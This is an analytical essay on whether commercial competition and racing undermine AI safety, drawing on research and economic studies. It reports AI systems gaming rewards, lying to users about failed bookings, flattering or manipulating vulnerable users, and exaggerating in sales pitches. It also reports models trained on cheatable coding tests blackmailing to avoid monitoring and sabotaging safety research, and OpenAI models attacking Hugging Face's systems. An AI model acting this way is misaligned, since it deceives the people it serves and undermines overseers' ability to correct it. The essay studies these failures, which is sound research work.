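OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in either of its accounts, so the episode is not evidence of racing. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would probably also have made it flatter users, but it would have had less reason to care whether people enjoyed the product. The commercial goal therefore plausibly contributed to the flaw, through both the choice of training signal and the decision to launch. The episode is weak evidence about loss of control, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and reversed it.

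Meta's choice of training signal had a more explicit commercial purpose. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama model on Love reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a response from the Meta AI chatbot (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. People attach a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict which responses would get one and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

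In a live test of at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the predicted hearts increased Love reactions by 9.7%, and three times that weight increased them by 28%. The model's helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The prediction model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. With too much weight on hearts, the trained model also repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in training without doing what it was meant to measure.

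A developer with nothing to sell could have used the same method, but would have had little reason to choose a signal because it predicted whether customers came back. Han and colleagues saw that helpfulness and safety were reduced before deciding what to recommend, and they preferred the smaller weight. Their results describe a worse product that was commercially attractive, and nothing in them suggests that Meta would have had trouble correcting the model.

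### Picking out the users who can be fooled

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They wrote that companies would find it attractive partly because user ratings cost nothing and satisfied users tend to use a product more. The researchers let a small version of Llama talk to simulated users, trained it on the conversations those users rated highly or badly, and repeated the process.

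The model soon behaved in ways that its original safety training had nearly always prevented. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when the user wanted approval. As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave honest reports of it bad ratings.

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, but behaved properly with the other 98%. Two percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be 10 million people. Yet the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

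Attempts to correct the behaviour sometimes made it harder to see. When Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, the model scored better on standard tests but behaved hardly any better in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking at all.

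Williams and colleagues had no chatbot to sell and were not racing to release one, so their result doesn't depend on the profit motive once a developer has chosen to reward approval. Companies have more reason to make that choice, and extra time would not remove the incentive that rewarding approval creates. The experiment is more relevant to loss of control than OpenAI's episode is, because efforts to correct the model partly failed. But the researchers designed the simulated users to give faulty feedback and could have stopped the training at any point.

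### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models trained to win customers, voters and attention. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people commented and said which they preferred. One method trained the model on the version most of them chose. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict their comments.

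El and Zou then compared each trained model with the original model and used GPT-4o to check their messages for harmful content. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The two sales figures come from different training methods. The gains are percentage points above 50% in a direct comparison with the original model, and the rises in harmful content are percentage increases from low starting rates. The table pairs results from the same method and gives harmful content as a share of all messages.

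| Task | Model and training | Gain over original model | Harmful content before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation, 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen, preferred version only | 0.1 points | Misrepresentation, 0.9% to 1.4% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | Disinformation, 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | Disinformation, 1.7% to 4.8% |
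| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | Disinformation, 7.8% to 5.5% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen misrepresented products more often without selling noticeably more of them. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar details instead of short biographies, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. However, disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

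Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This supports the claim that success with a simulated audience carries over to people, but it doesn't show that the false statements persuaded them.

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so the additional falsehoods were misaligned behaviour. But the competition was between two messages written by the same model, so the experiment did not test a race between companies. A health charity in no hurry could get the same exaggerations if it trained a model to win an audience, and another six months of the same training would not remove them. The flaw comes from the goal of persuading people, and selling things is one common reason to have that goal. False claims in advertisements are evidence of bad products, but they do not show that people would be unable to stop the systems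 that write them.

### When the company wants the steering

Advertising in chatbots looks like a similar problem, except that the company may want the model to influence the customer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) examined how models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a company's. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, including two from the original study.

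In one experiment, models acted as travel assistants on a website sponsored by three airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another flight on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. In another experiment, a user in financial distress talked to models that were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans. The open models promoted a payday loan in 958 of 1,000 cases, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

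Users in the flight experiment could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When they did, the open models' average fell from 47% to 1%. Maier and colleagues did not expect such comparisons to solve the problem of harmful loans.

The models in the experiments received the sponsor's wishes as instructions and were not trained to earn advertising money. A model that promoted a lender was doing what the company had asked, so this is closer to corporate power than to misalignment. A developer without sponsors would have no reason to give the instruction. The commentary *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* on Schneier on Security raises the same concern about politics, where a chatbot might favour a party that had paid its owner.

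Advertising would be a case like sycophancy if a company trained a model to earn advertising income and the model did so in ways the company had not intended. Neither study tested this. Both show a conflict between company and customer that would get worse if the model obeyed the company perfectly.

### Rewards for beating the test

Companies also use reinforcement learning to teach skills that customers will pay for, and programming suits the method because software can check the answers. The developer gives the model a problem, runs automatic tests on its solution and rewards it if the tests pass. But a program can pass the tests without solving the problem. In an environment that Jose and Stastny (2026) built for *Shallow Beliefs*, a model could make the program exit before any test ran, or write the expected answers into the code. If the model tries such a trick even occasionally, the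 reward makes it use the trick more often.

According to Jose and Stastny, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack on programming tasks also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds that nobody trained for. One explanation is that the model learns to act like the sort of character who would cheat.

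The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats but doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour, perhaps because cheating with permission no longer suggests a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues note that the Anthropic researchers also tried ordinary training for good behaviour afterwards, but that one model remained misaligned in some contexts.

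Jose and Stastny repeated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests wrong, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time after a single pass through the problems. They then placed the models in invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced to watch it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to gain more influence.

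Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level in the runs without cheating, as did closing the loopholes in the tests that allowed cheating.

Jose and Stastny then tried to prevent the problem before reinforcement learning began. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it was unexpectedly more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its training runs had average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents.

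Other experiments gave mixed results on how far the effect spreads and how well the remedies work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, although an internal pattern associated with a toxic character became more active. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In several experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting stopped misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but that instructions worded like the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

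Training in good character isn't a reliable defence either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave an open OpenAI model this kind of training and then rewarded it on programming tasks that allowed cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking.

### What would more time have changed?

Jose and Stastny produced reward hacking and wider misalignment at Redwood Research, a nonprofit with no product to launch. A developer without commercial goals would therefore get the same result from the same faulty tests. The experiment also shows that closing the loopholes in the tests before training works, but a developer in a hurry has less time to do this.

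Checking could also help before reinforcement learning starts, when developers often train a model on examples written by another model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that if only 1% of those examples contained cheating, the new model could learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. By the detection formula, a person who read 300 of the examples, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that cheated, provided they recognised it. Even a hurried company could therefore find out that it had a problem, though removing all the cheating examples would take much longer.

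The experiments on reward hacking are the most relevant to loss of control, because blackmailing people to avoid monitoring and sabotaging safety research would both make a system harder to correct. If OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answer key and improve their score, they cheated in a related way, and they were far more capable than the models in these experiments. But Jose and Stastny gave their model tests that invited cheating, told it how to cheat and then measured its behaviour in invented situations. None of this shows that a commercial model would act the same way with real people, or that nobody could stop it if it did.

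The evidence ties profit most closely to the less dangerous behaviour. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to train models on ratings and sales, and this training has produced flattery and false advertising. Sabotage and blackmail appeared in models trained on faulty programming tests, which any developer could write with or without a profit motive.

The comparison with a non-commercial developer may understate the strength of the bridging argument, because it assumes that both developers would use the same training method, and competition can influence that choice. A company whose rival has a more likeable chatbot has a reason to train on users' ratings. A company whose rival has a model that writes better code has a reason to add thousands of automatically graded programming tasks before anyone has checked them properly. A developer in less of a hurry might use fewer tasks, or wait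 until researchers understood the side effects.

Closing every loophole is also much harder for a company with thousands of tasks than it was for two researchers with 103 problems, and a developer can close only the loopholes that someone has noticed. Racing is one cause of what the model learns if the company knows about a loophole and starts training anyway to keep up with a rival. But even a developer that isn't racing could train a model on tasks with a loophole nobody has noticed.

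## Can competition also make AI safer?

A model that flatters its users or cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and in a competitive market its customers can switch to another. People who trust markets to deal with the risks of AI argue that competition therefore gives companies a reason to fix these faults as well as a reason to hurry.

### The case for the market

Economists who study product safety generally accept that markets encourage it. According to Askell and colleagues, if a market worked well and everyone knew how much harm a product was likely to do, companies should spend the amount on safety that is best for society.

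The argument may become stronger as AI systems do more. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem can tolerate occasional nonsense. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email, customer records and bank account needs the agent to do what it is told and nothing else. A developer that can't align its models might be unable to sell an agent to such a business. Premise 2 of the bridging argument, that safety effort slows developers down, would then be wrong about much of the work that matters.

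The best historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 as safety research, to teach machines goals that nobody could write as a formula. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to make its GPT-3 model follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT was trained in much the same way and came out later that year.

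Every frontier company then had a commercial reason to use the method. But customers hadn't paid for its invention. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, and the researchers did the work years before anyone could sell the result. The method can also teach a model to flatter people, as happened when OpenAI trained on users' ratings for a 2025 update.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, took a more sweeping position in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted companies of every size to be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is code, not a living thing with evolved motives. He was arguing that the danger is imaginary, not that competition will remove it. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's models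 attacked another company's systems without having evolved motives. A defence of markets is more convincing if it accepts that the danger is real.

### Copying a rival's good practice

Amodei accepts the danger but still sees a use for competition. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid looking worse to customers, the public or the researchers they hope to hire. Anthropic then loses its advantage, but the whole industry is safer.

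Safety frameworks are the usual example of competition making AI safer. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. Imitation probably played a part, but so did governments. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

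Publishing a framework is easy, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. The framework's most expensive promises are harder to keep, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its pledge to pause. Companies can also copy a weaker rule as easily as a better one, and OpenAI's exception for rivals allows it to do so. A good practice is likely to spread if the embarrassment of lacking it would hurt a company more than adopting it would. This is true of publishing a document, but much less often true of a six-month delay.

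### When safety wins customers from a rival

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models the case for markets mathematically. One provider sells several companies access to an AI model, which they use in competing products. In the paper's example, the companies are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's. Safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider decides how much training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own training before they compete for customers.

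An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more. Some of the extra sales come from its rivals, so they benefit the agency but not the industry as a whole. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than it would if they all maximised their combined profit. The wish to take business from rivals makes companies hurry in the race models, but it makes them safer in this model because safety reduces costs and investing in it doesn't slow a company down.

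An agency's own benefit from cutting accident costs exceeds the industry's benefit by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ (gamma) measures how interchangeable their products are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five agencies and a γ of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents, each agency has nearly twice as much safety training behind its product as would maximise the industry's profit.

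Adding competitors can still reduce safety. When more agencies share the market, each sells less and saves less by preventing accidents. With the same figures, the product of each of five agencies gets about a fifth less safety training than the product of each of two would, if the agencies do some of the training themselves. Competition raises safety spending above what the industry would choose, but it also reduces the profits that pay for that spending.

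The provider may invest too little in training. Its training improves every agency's product, so the industry would benefit from a lot of it. But the provider pays for the training before it negotiates fees, and then keeps only the share of the benefit it wins by bargaining. Suppose it wins half and charges a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount. It then supplies about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit, as long as the agencies also do some training. If it charges for each use instead, the agencies use the model less, and in the five-agency example the figure falls to about an eighth. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates alone and doesn't want to pay to make its rivals' products safer.

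Frontier companies correspond to the provider in the model, so its encouraging result applies mainly to the businesses that build on their systems. The model has only one provider, so it also leaves out any race to build the underlying AI. It covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as offensive replies and bad advice, and assumes that this training never makes the AI less useful.

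### Which failures does a market punish?

People who expect competition to make AI safer and people who warn about racing can both be right, because they are describing different kinds of failure. Markets reward safety when failures are visible, happen soon, can be traced to the maker and hurt its customers, but reward it poorly when failures are rare, delayed, hidden or harmful mainly to outsiders.

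A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. Let p be the chance that a fault causes a failure and H the harm it would do. Let s be the chance that people notice the failure and trace it to the company, and c the share of the harm that then returns to the company through lost sales and damages. If the bill arrives after T years and the company discounts the future at a rate r, the fault's expected cost to the company today is

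p × s × c × H / (1 + r)^T

Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, and the company could remove it for $40 million. If customers suffer the harm at once and everyone knows whose product caused it, 80% of the cost might return to the company. Leaving the fault in place would then cost the company an expected $80 million, so it removes the fault. Now suppose the harm to society is just as large but falls on outsiders, who have a 30% chance of tracing it to the company and, if they do, recover half of their losses ten years later. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected cost to the company is less than $6 million, so it leaves the fault in place.

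Competition mainly affects c. When a product fails its customers, a company with close rivals loses sales, while a monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go. Extra rivals don't help strangers, because strangers have no business to take elsewhere. If protecting strangers makes the product slower or more expensive, competition gives the company a reason to protect them less.

Customers sometimes protect outsiders without meaning to. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the people inside. A driver who insists on good brakes makes the road safer for everyone. Owners will likewise want an AI agent fixed if it deletes their files. But an owner may not mind if an agent breaks into someone else's computer to finish the owner's work sooner, unless the victim finds out.

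### Damage larger than the company

Lawsuits can protect people who were never customers, because a court can make a company pay for harm to anyone. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this protection weakens when the damage is more than the company can pay. In one example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000. In another, an electricity company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spends too little on its safety.

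In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the damage. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. A company with assets of y, if it is liable for every accident it causes and cares only about its average result, instead minimizes x + p(x)y. The two levels of care differ when y is smaller than L. Shavell also finds that care increases with assets, and that someone with very few assets takes no care at all.

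Consider an AI company worth $100 billion whose system has a 2% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Safety work costing $1.5 billion would halve that chance. The work would save society an expected $10 billion but save the company only $1 billion, so the company doesn't do it.

The incentive is stronger if the company is liable only when it has been careless. It then escapes liability by doing the work, while skipping it carries a 2% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The company would therefore spend the $1.5 billion. But a court has to know what proper care would have been, and nobody yet knows this for aligning very capable AI.

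Companies also have less reason to insure themselves against such losses. If the person with $30,000 bought insurance for the full $100,000, then 70% of the premium would go toward covering losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

### Four AI failures

The table places four kinds of AI failure on this scale. The gradings are judgements, since nobody has measured the pressure from customers in each case.

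| Failure | Would people notice and trace it? | Who suffers? | Pressure from the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Often, though sometimes months later | Customers and people whose data they hold | Fairly strong |
| Sycophancy | Quickly if it is gross, perhaps never if it is mild | Customers, who may enjoy it | Mixed |
| Unauthorised agent action | Only if someone detects it and keeps good records | Customers or outsiders | Strong for customers, weak for outsiders |
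| Loss of control | Perhaps not until it is too late | Potentially everyone | Very weak |

Business customers answer to lawyers, security staff and their own clients, so an AI company can lose large contracts over a leak. Sycophancy is harder for customers to judge because the users it harms may like it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but a company whose model agrees with users only slightly too often might retain them for years.

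Hugging Face was better placed than most outsiders to make OpenAI respond, because it is a well-known technology company that could detect and disclose the break-in. A small charity whose server an agent had quietly misused would have had much less influence.

The judgment-proof problem applies to loss of control in its most extreme form, and there may be no later sales for customers to withhold.

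Market optimists can reasonably reply that smaller failures would probably come before a serious loss of control, and that customers can punish those failures. A company that removed the causes of every unauthorised action by its agents might also remove the cause of a later loss of control. This works only if the company corrects the underlying goal and not just the behaviour people noticed. Customers who see only test scores would also reward superficial corrections like those Williams and colleagues observed.

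### Vehicle inspections

Economists have measured the effect of competition in other industries, and vehicle inspections are a good test because driving a polluting car harms mainly other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that ought to fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and because most stations also sell repairs, losing a driver can mean losing repair work too.

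Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with one more rival, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The estimate was similar after Bennett and colleagues controlled for the neighbourhood and each car's age, mileage, make and model.

They also had to rule out that nearby stations simply learn tricks from one another. Some stations test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a utility, so they have no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. New stations, which had not yet built up a clientele, were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency.

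The effect was far larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. For *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of older cars as new competitors entered some of these areas. A rival's entry raised the pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution rose by about 20%. Pass rates began to climb at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes before drivers had a choice.

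Most of the harm came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors made little difference. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where stations already had many competitors.

Chilean stations also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, but the researchers found no increase in road accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers learn about mechanical problems anyway, and then repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers don't have the same reason to repair an exhaust that pollutes other people's air, which fits the condition about who suffers. However, accidents have so many causes that the study could have missed a small increase.

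The closest parallel in AI is a company that tests models for their developers. If developers can choose their tester, the tester known for easy passes may win the most work. Developers are a looser comparison, since few customers ask for a dangerous model the way drivers ask for a pass. But if the Chilean pattern does apply to developers, most of the harm came when the second serious competitor entered, and going from five frontier companies to four would help very little.

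### A race for scientific credit

Scientists race for credit instead of customers, so their work can be used to study haste with less interference from profit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The archive is useful for this purpose because it records when teams were working on the same protein and gives each structure objective quality scores, such as how much detail the experiment captured.

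Hill and Stein predicted each structure's importance from facts that a scientist would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a substantial difference.

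Hill and Stein's estimates barely changed when they allowed for complexity, which might make important proteins harder to work on. The link between importance and poor quality was also weaker among teams that receive government money to fill gaps in the archive and care less about publishing first. In a separate survey experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

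This is good evidence that fear of coming second can reduce care, even among people with little direct financial stake. It also complicates the case for visibility, because teams hurried even though anyone can look up the quality scores. The scientist who publishes first gets most of the credit. Customers who could see every fault in an AI model might likewise tolerate many of them to have the most capable model a few months earlier. Making failures visible improves safety only if the penalty developers face for them is larger than the reward for being first.

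Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. A company can similarly retrain a disappointing model, but nobody could start over after an irreversible loss of control. A result in standard deviations of protein quality is also not a measure of how much racing increases the risk from AI.

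### Airlines

Airlines come close to meeting the conditions under which markets should reward safety. Crashes are sudden and public, everyone knows which airline was flying, and most of the victims are its customers. But crashes are rare, and passengers can't inspect maintenance records.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She tested whether an airline had more accidents after a poor financial year, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience and changes in technology. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

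The main estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Rose found a larger and more precise effect when she compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was strongest for small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect.

The United States largely stopped regulating airline fares and routes in 1978. Rose noted elsewhere that many people worried the airlines' good safety record had depended on these economic rules. She found no increase in accident risk after deregulation, which counts against the idea that more competition always makes a dangerous industry less safe. But technology was improving throughout the period, and the government kept setting and enforcing safety standards, so competition alone doesn't explain the safety record.

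Later research complicates the connection with profit. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, it was 7% less likely to have an accident. Managers close to a target may trim safety spending without quite deciding to, because a small saving would be enough to reach it. If AI executives behave the same way, they would be most tempted to skip a test when they were close to meeting a launch date or revenue target.

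Rose measured profit, not the number of rivals, so her result suggests that competition endangers safety when it leaves a company short of money. That could well be true of a small AI developer struggling to pay for computing power. But OpenAI and Anthropic can raise tens of billions of dollars, and the time that safety work takes is a bigger problem for them than the money.

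## Could either danger exist without the other?

Hill and Stein studied biologists who hurried to win scientific credit and did worse work as a result. People can evidently race without a profit motive, so some of the danger from AI might remain even if nobody stood to make money from it. Conversely, even if every AI system did exactly what its developer intended, a company that owned the best one might impose its decisions on everyone else.

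### Racing without capitalism

The first objection came from a reader, Grunewald, after Lovely shared his Jacobin essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay had summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". Grunewald agreed that capitalist competition is one of the forces that speed AI up and make safety harder, but he denied that capitalism is special in this respect. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without private shareholders, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. Grunewald saw no sign that it handled dangerous technology more safely. He cited Sverdlovsk, where a military laboratory released anthrax spores in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. He added that in China, probably the second most capable country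 in AI, the state sets many of the industry's priorities and directs or provides part of the investment.

Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl show that a state can neglect safety, but neither is a clear case of racing. A missile accident in October 1960 is a better example of a race in which nobody involved stood to profit from going faster. The superpowers were competing to deploy long-range missiles, and Soviet officials in a hurry to test a new one had technicians repair it on the launch pad with its fuel still loaded. It exploded and killed dozens of people, including Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces.

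Lovely replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview with him, that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely said he had tried to describe the world as it is, without claiming much about what would happen under another system. But he found it interesting that the leading AI developers were all corporations. He suggested that a company can raise its profits enormously by replacing paid workers with machines, while a government has more reason to hesitate because it has to weigh economic growth and military advantage against unrest and lost popularity. He also expected governments to accept more of the cost of reducing a risk to everyone, whereas companies tend to pass that risk on to society.

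Another participant gave an economic reason to expect capitalism to advance AI faster. Progress in AI depends largely on accumulating computing hardware, and under capitalism whoever owns the hardware keeps the income from it. A central planner could decide to spend a fifth of the national income on computers, but might gain little more from it than any other citizen. The person who replied conceded that capitalism probably does advance AI faster, but doubted that the difference is large enough to make the economic system a useful way to think about the risk of extinction.

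Lovely's explanation works best for a government that answers to its public and doesn't feel threatened from abroad. An autocrat might expect AGI to make his position more secure. Lovely had seen claims that China's rulers cared more about narrow tools that help them stay in power, such as facial recognition, but he had not yet looked into this in depth.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include profit, and the race in it is driven by enmity, or how much each team minds losing. If two hostile governments took over the companies, and each feared the other's victory as much as a disaster, enmity would rise to its maximum and the leader would cut safety further. A single government with no foreign rival would choose complete safety. So removing the profit motive could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the motive that replaces it.

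National rivalry is also hard to separate from corporate interest. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *Artificial Power* that the supposed arms race between the United States and China has become a label for industrial policies that boost the technology industry and help it avoid regulatory scrutiny. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, which studies and criticises the power of technology companies. If they are right, some of the apparent contest between states is a result of lobbying and would weaken if the companies had less to gain.

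Brennan and colleagues also think companies have shaped the kind of AI that exists, as well as how fast it has developed. Around 2012, researchers found they could improve existing methods substantially just by using more data and computing power. The large technology companies already controlled much of both, so they hired the researchers who could use these resources and came to dominate the main conferences. On this account, without those companies, AI might use different methods and have different faults. But greater scale did improve the methods, and a rich state could have pursued those gains too.

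### Racing to be the careful one

Some people have entered the race because they feared what others would build. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said human-level AI could bring great benefits or do great damage, and that once such AI was within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Its donors committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

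On the day of OpenAI's launch, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced a text saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Whatever the reason, safety was part of the case for OpenAI from the beginning, and so was the wish to lead. An institution can't stay in the lead without keeping up with its rivals, so OpenAI had a reason to race before it had any shareholders. When it had only 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI already stated on its mission page that it meant to build safe AGI itself and spread the benefits widely.

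In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited return, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff to keep up. OpenAI's history therefore supports both sides. As Grunewald's argument would predict, profit didn't start its effort, but without investors it would have had to find another rich backer or fall behind.

Several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. It also warns that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic nevertheless builds frontier models, arguing that researchers need access to the most capable systems to study many of the dangers. This made it another competitor,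 and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous.

These are self-descriptions, written partly to attract staff and goodwill, and a founder may also want wealth or fame. But OpenAI chose to be a nonprofit, which meant giving up the usual way of rewarding investors. That choice makes its early motive more believable than a slogan would be.

Good intentions can even intensify a race. A developer that believes its rival is reckless will see losing to that rival as almost as bad as causing a disaster itself, which the model represents as an enmity close to 1. If two developers each believe they are more careful than the other, both will cut safety to stay ahead, even if neither is motivated by profit.

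### If alignment is very hard

A harder objection is that even a slow, public-spirited project with no rivals might fail to align a very capable system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the pessimistic view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

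Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI systems without choosing the goals that form inside them. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no energy in them. They expect training to leave AI systems with goals just as far from what their makers intended. People can correct a weak system with strange goals and learn from the mistake, but a superhuman system might resist correction, so its developers would have to succeed on the first attempt.

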